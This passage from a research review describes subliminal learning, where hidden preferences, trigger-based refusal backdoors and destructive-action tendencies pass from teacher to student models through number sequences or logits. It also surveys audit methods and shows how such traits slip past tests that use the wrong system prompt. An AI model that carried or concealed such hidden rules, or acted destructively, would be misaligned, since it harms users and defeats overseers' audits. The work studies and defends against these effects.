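Simon Schrodi and colleagues had earlier looked for the signal in the data and identified divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. For example, after "378, 232", an owl-loving teacher might be most likely to continue with 489 and a cat-loving teacher with 550. At most other positions, both teachers would choose the same number, so those positions give the student no information about which teacher wrote the list. When the researchers left the divergence tokens out of the training signal, most of the transfer disappeared. Tang and Yen marked positions in their science answers in much the same way.

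The student gets the information from divergence tokens, and what it learns can be described as a steering vector. These findings are consistent, because learning the teacher's vector should help the student most at the positions where that vector changed which token the teacher produced.

Another early explanation was token entanglement. Because a model represents many words with shared internal values, raising the probability of "owl" can also raise the probability of "087", and training on "087" might then make "owl" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled numbers from the data and still found transfer, so entanglement can't be the main route.

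Whether the order of the numbers matters seems to depend on the model. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers from a teacher's answers, most of the transfer vanished. Schrodi and colleagues found the same in two other models. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest that a teacher writing numbers behaves much like a random network, in which a small change to the input scrambles the output, so even slight edits to the data destroy the signal.

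Tang and colleagues got a different result. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then built artificial sequences by drawing every number independently at those frequencies. In three versions of Pythia-160M, these sequences passed on 40–92% as much of the preference as the teacher's real sequences did. In four larger models from the OLMo family, they passed on only 5–36% as much. Developers therefore can't rely on shuffling to clean a dataset, because number frequencies alone can pass part of the preference to some students.

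### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments trained only a LoRA adapter. Nief, Fu and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that subliminal learning is a by-product of this method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from teachers with preferences for various animals, and varied the adapter's rank, which limits how complicated a change the adapter can make. The table shows how often the students named their teacher's animal.

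| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 10.6% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 21.4% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 46.3% | 37.1% | 10.3% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 35.3% | 71.9% | 6.5% |

For each animal, the effect roughly follows an upside-down U as the adapter's rank increases, peaking at a middle rank and becoming weak at high ranks. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They suggest that the direct way to imitate the teacher is to memorise which numbers it tends to write. A student with a middle-rank adapter instead finds a shortcut that produces similar numbers but also gives it the teacher's preference for the animal. A student with more adjustable weights doesn't need the shortcut.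 This is plausible, but they don't know why only some runs find the shortcut, or why the best rank differs so much between animals.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. Qwen's standard prompt begins by telling the model that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. An owl student trained at rank 64 with this prompt named owls in 21.4% of its answers when tested with it, but in only 1.0% with an empty prompt and 1.6% with one that called it ChatGPT. Nief and colleagues switched the adapter on and off at individual words. In cat and eagle students, having it on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect, while having it on everywhere except that word restored very little.

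The prompt's wording mattered more than its position. When the researchers moved the same text from the system prompt to the start of the user's message, owl students trained at rank 128 named owls in 57.9% of their answers. Using the same prompt in training and testing did not guarantee an effect. Students trained and tested under the ChatGPT prompt named wolves up to 97.9% of the time but hardly ever named owls. Someone testing a student for an inherited trait could easily miss it by using the wrong prompt.

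Blank and colleagues published at about the same time and agree with much of this. In three different models, their animal preferences also failed to pass when they trained all the weights. But they think LoRA strengthens the effect rather than causes it. In a separate experiment, they used strong steering vectors, such as one for pirate talk, and trained all the student's weights. The students still learned the vectors, though less closely than with LoRA, and showed the traits less often. On this view, full fine-tuning usually leaves the vector too weak to change a student's favourite animal.

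Later evidence favours this view. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, published in November, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles text and images, on 100,000 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. They then used these students to interpret prompts for Qwen-Image, an image generator. With the prompt "My favorite animal.", two students whose language weights were all updated in training raised the share of cat pictures by 21.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12.5 to 30.2). Students trained with LoRA raised it by 9.9 points (3.7 to 16.7).

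This was a small check, with two students, one animal and one prompt, and it measured pictures instead of written answers. It contradicts the claim that the effect vanishes without LoRA, but the intervals overlap, so it doesn't show that full fine-tuning is more effective than LoRA. The students trained on ten times as many sequences as Nief and colleagues' students did, which may explain why the preference passed to them. Tang and colleagues also passed on a preference by training all the weights of Pythia-160M with plain SGD.

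The upside-down U may partly reflect how Nief and colleagues measured the effect. They counted answers that named the animal. Amjith and colleagues instead measured how much training raised the probability of the trait's name, which rose about 48-fold at rank 8 and 31-fold at rank 256. An answer that starts at 0.01% would still be rare after a 31-fold increase, so the increase would barely change a count of answers. But the two groups used different models, and nobody has applied both measures to the same students.

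Calling the effect an artifact of LoRA is therefore too strong. Nief and colleagues' results are still a practical warning that the strength of the effect varies enormously with settings a developer may choose for unrelated reasons. They also found that generating a new set of numbers from the same teacher changed the result more than repeating the student's training did.

### Students that learn a related trait

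A student may also end up with a slightly different trait from its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on the outputs of teachers with 30 favourite colours, 30 favourite animals or 30 favourite cities. For each student they measured the change in the probability of all 30 possible answers:

SL(*z*, *z*′) = average of ln[*p*<sub>after</sub>(*z*′) / *p*<sub>before</sub>(*z*′)]

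Here *z* is the teacher's favourite, *z*′ is a possible answer from the student, and the average is over ten questions. A teacher whose favourite was "emerald", for instance, could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of answering "emerald".

Across all their experiments, the teacher's favourite gained more than any of the other 29 answers in 24.7% of 900 cases, compared with the 3.3% expected if the answers gained at random. Another answer gained more in the remaining 678 cases, and in 508 of these, at least one answer that did so came from the same group as the favourite, such as another shade of green. Zhao and Zhong found similar clusters of related answers in five models, and also when teachers wrote chemical symbols, solutions to mathematics problems or computer code instead of numbers. As training went on, the students moved from a broad preference for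 related traits towards a more specific one.

Students can also learn the subject of a preference without learning whether the teacher likes or dislikes it. Amjith and colleagues prompted some teachers to hate cats. Students of these teachers named a cat in 39% of answers about which animal they loved, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). This did not happen with the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

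A company that wants to know whether a retired model's behaviour survives in a successor should therefore test for related behaviours as well as the original one. For example, if a bank's old screener penalised one postcode, the new one might penalise the neighbouring postcodes, although nobody has tested subliminal learning with rules of that kind.

An auditor may also be able to find the trait in the weights. Amjith and colleagues built a "weight lens", which scores each word by how strongly the student's adapter pushes activations in the direction associated with that word. They applied it to 30 students of teachers with a strong preference for one of three animals or three colours. Out of 12,688 English words, the lens ranked the teacher's trait first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. When another word came first, it was usually a close one, such as "kitten" for cat students.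 The method needs the original model and the adapter but not the training data, so an auditor could use it even after the data had been deleted. It also worked for traits with longer names, such as "stained glass", once the researchers had added those names to the list. It did worse when the teacher had a strong dislike. The top words were then mostly negative ones such as "coward", and the disliked thing never made the top ten. A postcode penalty might be even harder to recognise.

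### Whether the two models must share a base

Early results suggested that subliminal learning works only when the teacher and student share a base model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the answers of their letter-counting Qwen teacher, it counted correctly 9.5% of the time, against 9.3% for a control. Blank and colleagues exchanged numbers between Qwen and OLMo models in both directions, with three animals, and no student clearly gained a preference. Even within the Qwen2.5 family, numbers from a 7B teacher that preferred cats changed how often models of other sizes named cats by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. The change was +65.7 points for another copy of the 7B model.

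Blank and colleagues' explanation is that the vector's arbitrary effects on numbers depend on the model's particular weights. To test this, they checked whether a model's own steering vector helped it predict another model's numbers. OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. When two versions of OLMo shared a common origin, each version's vectors helped it predict the other's numbers, though less than they helped it predict its own.

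The separation between models isn't complete, however, as Amram found that Qwen's base model could partly read the hidden signals in OLMo's outputs, and vice versa. Tang and colleagues then tested which properties a student must share with its teacher to pick up the preference, using versions of Pythia-160M that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They trained thousands of students with many different settings on numbers from teachers that favoured one animal, and trained control students on numbers from unbiased models. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students.

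| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size (Pythia-160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

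In every row, far more students beat the controls than chance would explain. Transfer therefore does not require a shared base, but without one the effect is usually tiny. The conditions also made the effect easier to find. The models were small, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after such long training that the students' general command of language suffered. Among the larger OLMo models, which did not have this problem, 37% of students with different starting weights and pretraining data beat every control, by a median of 2.5 points. The studies that found nothing mostly used larger chat models and ordinary amounts of training, so they may have missed effects of this size.

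A shared starting point can also be hard to recognise. One set of the published Pythia models was supposed to have different random starting weights. Tang and colleagues found that it did not, and had to train new models for the comparison. A company that buys or downloads models from several suppliers would have even less chance of noticing a common origin.

The teacher and student need to share a base model mainly when the training data is as bare as number sequences. Ordinary text gives different models more in common, and Conmy's Gemma teacher passed distress to a Qwen student through such text. Tang and colleagues also found that preferences passed between most pairs of different models when the teacher scored the student's own text instead of supplying numbers.

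When a company retires a model, the successors most exposed to its preferences are those built from the same weights, which often include the next version of the same product. Tang and colleagues took teachers and students from different points in Pythia-160M's pretraining and found that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to pick one up developed separately. Teachers built from the 85,000-step version passed a stronger preference to students built from later versions than to students built from that same version. Testing a retired model's data only on that model may therefore underestimate the data's effect on a successor.

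## A preference followed through ten generations of models

The experiments with number sequences stopped after one teacher and one student. If a hidden trait died out soon after that, a company could remove it by releasing a few more versions of its model. In August 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* still listed as an open question whether such traits persist through several rounds of distillation.

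Vo and colleagues answered part of this question the following month. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, using 90 short exchanges in which every answer named the bird. This teacher then continued 30,000 number sequences, and a filter kept only the answers made up of digits, spaces and simple punctuation. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on these answers, had that student write the next 30,000, and repeated the process up to generation ten. Every student started from the same original weights, so only the numbers could carry the preference forward. The researchers ran three separate lineages, each with its own first teacher.

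### Two ways of measuring the preference

The researchers tested the models on 20 questions that ask for a choice of animal, such as which species a podcast should cover. They first used a keyword screen to measure the share of answers that mention an owl. Because a mention isn't always a preference, a human annotator and seven language models checked 340 answers without seeing the screen's results. The annotator's judgements matched those results on all 340 answers, and the models' majority judgement matched on 339.

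The second measure, an activation probe, uses the model's internal activations just before it starts to answer. It takes three steps:

1. For each teacher, subtract the original model's activations from the teacher's and average the difference over a separate set of 20 questions. This gives a list of values describing how the owl training changed the teacher.
2. To score one lineage, add the lists from the other two teachers and scale the result to length one. Call this direction *v*. Leaving out the lineage's own teacher keeps that teacher's quirks out of the measure.
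3. For a model *M* and a question *q*, the score is *v* · [*h*(*M*, *q*) − *h*(original, *q*)], where *h* stands for the activations and the dot means multiplying matching values and adding them up.

The score is therefore how far a model has moved from the original in the direction the teachers moved. For example, if there were only two activations and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), a teacher that moved by (6, 8) would score 10. A student that moved by (5, 1) would score 3.8, or 38% of the teacher's score, because it moved about half as far and partly in another direction.

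### How the preference faded

| Models | Answers mentioning owls | Probe score as a share of the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 100% | 100% |
| Generation one | 55.6% | about 75% |
| Generation ten | 21.1% | 57.5% |
| Original model | 0% (of 300 answers) | 0% by definition |

Both measures fell most at the first step, the only one where the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, the rate of owl answers fell by about a tenth per generation on average. At generation ten, the three lineages mentioned owls in 12, 11 and 15 of 60 answers.

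The probe score fell more slowly, by about 7% with each doubling of the number of generations. If that trend continued, the score would still be 45% of the teacher's at generation 100, though this extrapolates to ten times the length of the experiment.

It is unclear whether the owl answers would eventually stop. A curve that declines steadily towards zero fits the ten generations fairly well, but one that levels off at 23% fits slightly better. The first curve would fall to about 9% by generation 20, so twice as many generations would probably be enough to distinguish them.

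Two other lineages served as comparisons. One was a neutral control, whose first model had no owl training. Its probe scores stayed close to zero for two generations, so training on numbers generated by a model does not produce the shift by itself.

The other lineage began with a teacher that chose owls as reliably as the other teachers but answered most of the number prompts with words. Only 444 of its 30,000 answers passed the filter, and its students did not show the preference, probably because they had so little training data. Vo and colleagues call this lineage extinguished. When they trained students on 444 examples from one of the successful teachers, owl answers to an earlier set of questions fell from 36.7% to 3.9%, close to the original model's 2.5%. The extinguished lineage's students still had probe scores of 15–18% of their teacher's, so a model with a low positive score may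 never express the preference.

### When the preference disappears from the answers

The researchers had used Qwen's default system prompt throughout training. When they tested the generation-ten students with an empty system prompt instead, none of 180 answers mentioned an owl. The teachers still mentioned owls in 75–87% of their answers under the same conditions, so the questions could still bring out the preference. A prompt telling the students that they were ChatGPT had nearly the same effect as the empty one, with three owl answers in 180.

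Nief and colleagues had already seen this dependence on the prompt after a single training step. Vo and colleagues add the internal measurement. With the empty prompt, the probe score was still positive on all 20 questions in all three lineages, at a little over a quarter of the teachers' scores. The extinguished lineage and the neutral control scored about zero with the same prompt.

They then tested whether the students' internal change could produce owl answers without the default prompt. They measured how each generation-ten student's activations differed from the original model's, and added this difference to the original model as a steering vector. With the empty prompt, the original model now mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, compared with 21.1% under the default prompt. Steering vectors from the neutral control and the extinguished lineage produced no owls.

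So the students had learned something that can cause the preference without the default prompt. This doesn't prove that a student run without that prompt has a suppressed preference for owls, because the researchers measured the displacement with the default prompt in place, added it to a different model, and scaled it to almost the size of that model's normal activations. The probe scores are more direct evidence that part of the trait remains in the student, but they can't show what would make the student express it.

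#### What a behavioural test would miss

The generation-five students mentioned owls in about 30% of their answers under the default prompt, but in only one of 180 answers when the system prompt was empty. An auditor who tested them only with the empty prompt would probably conclude that the preference had disappeared and approve the models as a source of training data. But their data still passed the preference on, and under the default prompt their descendants five generations later mentioned owls in 21.1% of their answers.

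Testing under every system prompt that the company uses would have caught this. The questions also need to cover related traits, as the work on neighbouring colours and animals suggested. Vo and colleagues found a preference for another species in 12 of 360 answers from generations five and ten, and the keyword screen misses such answers. They found none in 960 answers from the original model, the teachers, the first students and the control lineages.

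An internal test may not be available either, because the probe requires the teachers, and a company may have deleted a retired model's weights. Vo and colleagues looked for substitutes in the original model. One was the difference between its activations on questions about owls and on neutral questions, but by generation ten this no longer gave a clearly positive score in two of the lineages. A contrast between owls and dolphins stayed positive, but so did a dummy contrast between two sets of questions about dolphins. Anyone with the student and the original model can still calculate the student's displacement, but they have to work out what it does.

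### How far the result reaches

The rates describe lineages in which the models passed on the preference. The researchers chose one of the three teachers in advance and the other two because the filter kept most of their answers. Of eight teachers trained in the same way, two lost over 97% of their answers to the filter. A randomly chosen lineage could therefore easily have ended at the first step, though a company could make up for heavy losses by generating more data.

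The trait was also harmless and unusually strong, with the teachers naming owls in every answer. A slight bias might become undetectable much sooner. All the students in the three lineages used rank-16 LoRA adapters on only one part of the network. When the researchers gave teachers larger adapters, the teachers wrote about owls in 72–83% of their number answers. The filter removed most of this data, and their students mentioned owls in less than 2% of their answers.

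Starting each generation from the same original weights probably helped the preference survive, because number sequences pass on preferences best between models that share a base. Companies replace their base models from time to time, which might end a chain like this one. They also mix data from many sources, whereas each student here learned only from its predecessor. But a company that continues training from the previous version's weights can carry a trait forward even if the new training data doesn't transmit it.

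Experiments by Roe and colleagues on visible traits show how much the data matters. When they trained each model on 250 or 1,000 of its predecessor's texts, a mystical, effusive tone stayed about equally strong from round to round. The owl preference lost about a tenth of its strength per round. The difference is plausible because the texts display the tone, while the numbers contain only a trace of the owl preference. But Roe and colleagues had a model score the tone out of 100, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

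The rare cases where a trait grew stronger were mostly due to chance in a particular run. When Roe and colleagues repeated some of them with new random seeds, superstitious optimism grew again in none of ten runs and sycophancy in five of ten. When they also retrained the first model, neither trait grew again. Growth usually ruined the models' writing, and the most optimistic models ended up repeating lucky emojis, which any user would notice.

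Growth happened reliably only in continued preference training, where it was harder to notice. The text stayed fairly coherent, although the sentences became much shorter. Nobody has yet tested whether a hidden preference would also grow under this kind of training.

### Searching the data for an unknown trait

Vo and colleagues knew that they were looking for owls. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, try to identify a trait from the training data without knowing what it is. They start from the case where a system prompt, *s*\*, gave the teacher its preference. For any candidate prompt *s*, they calculate how badly the original model predicts the teacher's answers:

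*L*(*s*) = average of −ln *p*(answer | question, *s*) = *H* + *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*p*<sub>*s*\*</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>*s*</sub>)

*H* is the unavoidable randomness of the teacher's answers and doesn't depend on *s*. The KL divergence is zero when the candidate gives the same predictions as the real prompt and positive otherwise. With unlimited data, the real prompt would therefore have the lowest score, and under mild conditions no other prompt would score as low.

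Trying every possible system prompt is impossible, so their method, SALVE, first replaces the prompt's words with 128 adjustable lists of numbers and trains these to predict the data. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the numbers into words, and builds up the text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that predict the data best.

Given number sequences from Qwen models that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method, LARGO, did so in 7, and seven other methods never did. The original model's prediction error was 0.516 with the default prompt and 0.410 with the real one. SALVE's prompts lowered it to 0.437 on average, about three-quarters of the reduction achieved with the real prompt. One of the other methods achieved 60% of that reduction with gibberish, so predicting the data well does not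 guarantee a readable explanation.

SALVE also worked on data from Llama models, even though students trained on that data in the usual way barely changed their preferences. The preference appeared when Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the students' system prompt, or trained only the part of the model that converts tokens into internal values. A company that tests an old dataset by training one student on it could therefore wrongly conclude that the data is harmless.

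The method is much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. In about a third of those runs, the search's candidates included a prompt that named the animal, but the search selected a different prompt. The fine-tuned owl teachers might pose a similar problem, since there was no original prompt to recover. SALVE's prompts can also contain invented details. On data selected to encourage sycophancy, one recovered prompt contained a promise to give only compliments, followed by a warning about carbohydrates. Hu and colleagues have so far tested the method only on datasets that researchers built to carry a hidden effect. If a dataset has several effects, a single prompt may describe only the most obvious one.

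### Searching the student

If the training data is gone, an auditor can still compare a suspect student with its base model. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) do this in *Distill to Detect* by distilling the student once more. They freeze the base model and attach a cartridge, a small set of trainable values that acts like an invisible prefix of 16 tokens. They train the cartridge to reproduce the student's probabilities on 5,000 ordinary instructions.

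The suspect models favoured owls or the drink Fanta when asked about animals or drinks, but showed no such preference on other subjects. A cartridge is too small to copy everything, so it tends to copy the preference without the limit on when it appears. The combined model then brings up owls or Fanta on unrelated subjects. The table shows how often Petri, an AI agent that audits other models by questioning them, identified the preference in a session.

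| Base model and preference | Suspect model | Cartridge copy | LoRA copy | Full copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, owls | 37% | 70% | 10% | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Fanta | 33% | 100% | 47% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B, owls | 12% | 40% | 7% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B, Fanta | 8% | 47% | 7% | 3% |

The LoRA and full copies generally learned the preferences too, but they had enough capacity to copy the restraint as well. In a more realistic test, Talaei and colleagues gave an owl model further training in mathematics, and Petri still found the preference in 28 of 30 sessions with the cartridge copy.

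The results for Qwen are much weaker. At a 40% success rate, five independent sessions would find the preference at least once 92% of the time, but an auditor who didn't already know the preference couldn't tell a correct suspicion from a wrong one. The test conditions also made detection easier. The researchers instructed Petri to look for preferences, and they created those preferences by training models to imitate the effect of a system prompt, which a cartridge is well suited to copy. A bias acquired in another way might be harder to detect.

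Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for the trait in the weights of several students instead. One teacher produces datasets for different tasks, and each student is a copy of the base model trained on one of those datasets. They assume that the teacher's trait changes every student's weights similarly, while the skills each student learns depend on its task. Their method, STIFLE, estimates the direction of the trait as *S*⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length one, where Δ̄ is the students' average change in weights and *S* is the covariance matrix of those changes.

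If the changes along two directions are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing the average change along each direction by the variance of the changes along it. Suppose three students move by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait direction, and by 2, 6 and 10 along a direction for mathematical skill. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average update points mostly towards mathematics. The variances are 0.02 and 10.67. Dividing gives 50 for the trait and 0.56 for mathematics, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

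In experiments with animal preferences, Egan and colleagues estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from a student trained on a tenth task. This suppressed the preference with little loss of skill. To find out what an unknown direction means, they made the edit several times larger than needed to remove the trait. The model began mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions, and at still larger sizes it became incoherent. Such a large edit pushes the weights past zero in the opposite direction, so it may show an auditor what the trait is about without showing whether the student likes or dislikes it.

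STIFLE always returns some direction, even if the teacher had no hidden trait, so an auditor has to interpret the result. It also requires several varied datasets from the same teacher, which may not exist once the teacher is retired. The researchers tested it on one model with small adapters and have not tried it on traits that appear only under certain conditions.

Another audit fails on those conditional traits. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained students on teachers' probabilities after removing each teacher's preferred word from the training signal. The students still acquired the preference, but it was easy to find. Madl scanned the vocabulary for words that had become unusually probable compared with clean students, and the preferred word was among the top five in all 32 students tested from each of two model families.

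The same scan was little help with a student that had learned to agree with users' false claims. It detected a change, but no single word represented the behaviour, and editing the parts of the model linked to the flagged words left the behaviour intact. A clean scan is therefore no evidence against a conditional rule, such as declining applicants from a particular postcode.

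## Trigger-dependent refusals under distillation

Researchers usually study conditional rules by planting one in a model. They fine-tune a teacher to behave normally unless the prompt contains a particular trigger, which makes it do something else, such as refuse to answer. Security researchers call this a backdoor. It is the closest experimental equivalent of a hidden decision rule like the bank's postcode rule, because ordinary use doesn't reveal it. It is also simpler than most real rules, since the researchers know the trigger and choose a response that is easy to count.

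### A refusal rule and exam knowledge in the same experiment

Mansurov and colleagues' GPQA experiment was half of a comparison between two hidden properties. They trained some teachers on questions from GPQA or ARC-Challenge, another science test, and others on about 1,000 instructions, half of which contained a trigger and had a fixed refusal as the answer. They tried four triggers: the made-up word "BadMagic", two five-digit numbers, and a combination of common words. When the prompt contained the trigger, the second group of teachers refused 98.5–100% of the time.

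Mansurov and colleagues then trained students on either number sequences or answers to ordinary questions, with 3,000 examples of each. For each kind of data, they used either the teacher's sampled text or its logits. The table gives averages over four students from the Qwen and Gemma families, and the last column also averages over the four triggers.

| Training data | GPQA | ARC-Challenge | Refusals with the trigger present |
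|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 26.3% | 72.7% | 2.2% |
| Number sequences, text | 29.4% | 75.1% | 2.1% |
| Number sequences, logits | 28.2% | 74.7% | 9.9% |
| Ordinary answers, text | 31.1% | 75.9% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary answers, logits | 31.1% | 75.2% | 31.0% |

Exam knowledge passed through all four channels on average, though the gains were modest. The earlier control showed that part of the GPQA gain came from the procedure itself. The evidence from ARC-Challenge is better, because Qwen3-0.6B's score rose from 50.0% to 56.3% after training on number sequences from a teacher that had been trained on the test, but fell to 47.4% with sequences from a teacher that hadn't.

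The refusal rule did not pass through sampled text. Even with the trigger that did best overall, students trained on either kind of text refused only about 1.1% of the time. But with that same trigger, a Gemma-4B student trained on the logits of ordinary answers refused 85.5% of the time.

But that trigger consisted of common words, so the student had seen parts of it in ordinary prompts. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) shows that an attacker can design triggers to survive distillation. "BadMagic" better represents a rule that nobody designed to spread. With that trigger, Gemma-4B refused 41.5% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 16.5%, still far above any refusal rate that sampled text produced. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

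The researchers searched the students' answers for the teacher's exact refusal sentence and found it in none of them, so they had a judge model decide what counted as a refusal. Some students also gave a reason for refusing. One declined to write a database query, saying that "BadMagic" was not a valid keyword in the query language. The original models answered such prompts. An auditor who saw this refusal would probably take it for sensible input checking.

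### Why sampled text usually misses the rule

Suppose a teacher model always follows a rule whose trigger occurs in one prompt in a million. A student's training dataset of 10,000 prompts would then contain 0.01 triggered prompts on average, so about 99 in 100 such datasets would have no example of the rule. A developer would need around three million prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one.

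A rule that affects many real people produces many more examples. If 0.5% of the 50,000 applications in the bank's log came from the penalised postcode, the log would contain 250 examples of the postcode rule. A vendor training a new screener on that log would copy a visible pattern, even if nobody had looked for it. The results for rare triggers are therefore reassuring mainly about rules that almost never apply, such as special treatment for one named person.

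Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the number sequences contained no exam questions either. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that training on exam questions changes nearly all of the teacher's outputs, while a conditional rule changes them only when the trigger is present. But if the rule didn't change ordinary outputs at all, logits from ordinary prompts couldn't transmit it.

The planted rule slightly raised refusals even without the trigger, from 0.5% of test prompts for the original Qwen3-1.7B to 4–5.5% for its backdoored versions. A shift this small shows up in the logits at every prompt, but usually not in a single sampled answer.

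This could explain why students trained on logits refuse more often in general, but not how they connect refusing with a trigger that was never in their data. Shared starting weights may help, as they do with number sequences. With the common-word trigger, a Qwen3-1.7B student of a Qwen3-1.7B teacher refused 69.0% of the time, while the smaller Qwen3-0.6B refused 19.0% of the time. The smaller student also has less capacity, so the comparison can't show whether starting weights caused the difference.

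The kind of training data also affected how well each trigger transferred. When Gemma-4B learned from the logits of number sequences, it refused 35.0% of prompts containing the trigger 86465 but only 2.0% of those with the common words. When it learned from the logits of ordinary answers, it refused 44.0% of prompts with the number and 85.5% of those with the common words. A rule seems to pass more easily when its trigger resembles something in the training data. This evidence is only suggestive, because the pattern was weaker for the other number, 19152, and each figure comes from a single run.

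### A conditional rule carried by millions of numbers

Mansurov and colleagues conclude that sampled outputs don't transmit the refusal rule in their set-up. A different rule did transfer in an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, which used far more data. They trained a Qwen3.5-9B teacher to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. According to *Beyond Owls*, the teacher answered in French for 95.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. It then wrote number sequences, which contained neither names nor French.

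Three students trained on the logits of about 90,000 sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names (ranging from 15.0% to 38.8% between students) and 0.0% of other prompts. The rate was 20.2% on prompts with female names that the teacher had not trained on. The students had therefore learned both the behaviour and its condition.

A student trained only on sampled numbers peaked at 17.0% and ended training at 8.5%. It needed 4.5 million sequences, 1,500 times as many examples as Mansurov and colleagues used. It did not answer in French at all until it had seen about 3.4 million of them. The researchers had also given its teacher the rule in a different way, through a steering vector.

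The result depends on the training method. The main experiment used LoRA on only the attention layers. When the researchers applied adapters of the same rank to all the layers they could, the students never exceeded 1.0% French. The model had also already learned the category "female name" in pretraining, whereas "BadMagic" is an arbitrary string. A condition that the student can already represent may be easier to learn from weak evidence, though neither group tested this. Many hidden decision rules would use familiar conditions, such as a person's sex, nationality or employer.

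### Broad and conditional versions of one behaviour

Comparing exam knowledge with refusals, or refusals with French, involves many differences at once. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* allows a closer comparison because it covers broad and conditional forms of the same kind of behaviour. Some teachers had a general tendency to delete things. They wrote plans for safe tasks such as listing directories, and the researchers discarded every plan that mentioned deletion. When students of these teachers faced ambiguous tasks, such as a suspicious file, they chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original Llama model. The rate was 6.9% for a control group whose teacher had learned to take reversible actions in the same format.

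Another three teachers learned to act destructively only after a trigger phrase. Their students' rates of destructive action changed by −0.6, +0.2 and −1.0 percentage points, so the conditional behaviour didn't pass. The researchers warn that these teachers had learned the behaviour poorly, acting destructively on 18.4%, 34.8% and 64.4% of tasks when given the trigger. The third teacher had learned it fairly well, though, and its student still didn't pick it up. This suggests that the condition itself made transfer harder, but the evidence is limited to one teacher.

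### Measuring what sets off the refusal

A student that refuses prompts containing the trigger may have learned the teacher's rule, or it may refuse any prompt that contains something odd. Mansurov and colleagues compared prompts with and without the trigger but did not try other strange strings, so we can't tell from their figures which explanation is right.

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, tested for this. Their trigger was the string "tq", and their control strings were zx, qv, vk, jx, wz and zq. They measured selectivity, which is the refusal rate with the real trigger minus the average rate with the controls:

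*S* = *A* − (*C*<sub>1</sub> + *C*<sub>2</sub> + … + *C*<sub>6</sub>)/6

*A* is the share of prompts containing "tq" that a model refuses, and each *C* is the same share for one control string. A model that refuses only on "tq" scores 1, and one that reacts equally to every odd string scores 0. For the bank's screener, the controls would be applications with other postcodes.

For each of three model families, Sumit and colleagues trained three teachers with the trigger at a random place in the instruction and three with it always at the end. They distilled each teacher into a smaller student model from the same family using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. The students learned from both the teachers' text and their logits.

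For the Qwen2.5 teachers with a randomly placed trigger, the average refusal rate was 0.963 with "tq" and 0.514 with the controls, a selectivity of 0.449. Their students refused at rates of 0.161 and 0.186, a selectivity of −0.025, so they didn't recognise "tq" in particular. They also refused 12% of prompts with no added string. Someone who tested only "tq" might have taken the students' 16% refusal rate as evidence that a weakened rule had survived.

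### Inherited from the teacher or learned from the data

The distillation data contained 150 examples of the rule, so a student could have learned it from those alone. To test this, Sumit and colleagues trained more students without a teacher. These students saw the same prompts, but with human-written answers to the 2,850 ordinary ones and the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered ones. Comparing how well they and the distilled students learn the rule shows whether the examples were enough or the teacher contributed something else.

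| Family and trigger position | Teacher's selectivity | Distilled student's | No-teacher student's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 0.450 | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Qwen, end | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama, random | 0.612 | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Llama, end | 0.294 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma, random | 0.858 | 0.537 | 0.098 |
| Gemma, end | 0.866 | 0.805 | 0.771 |

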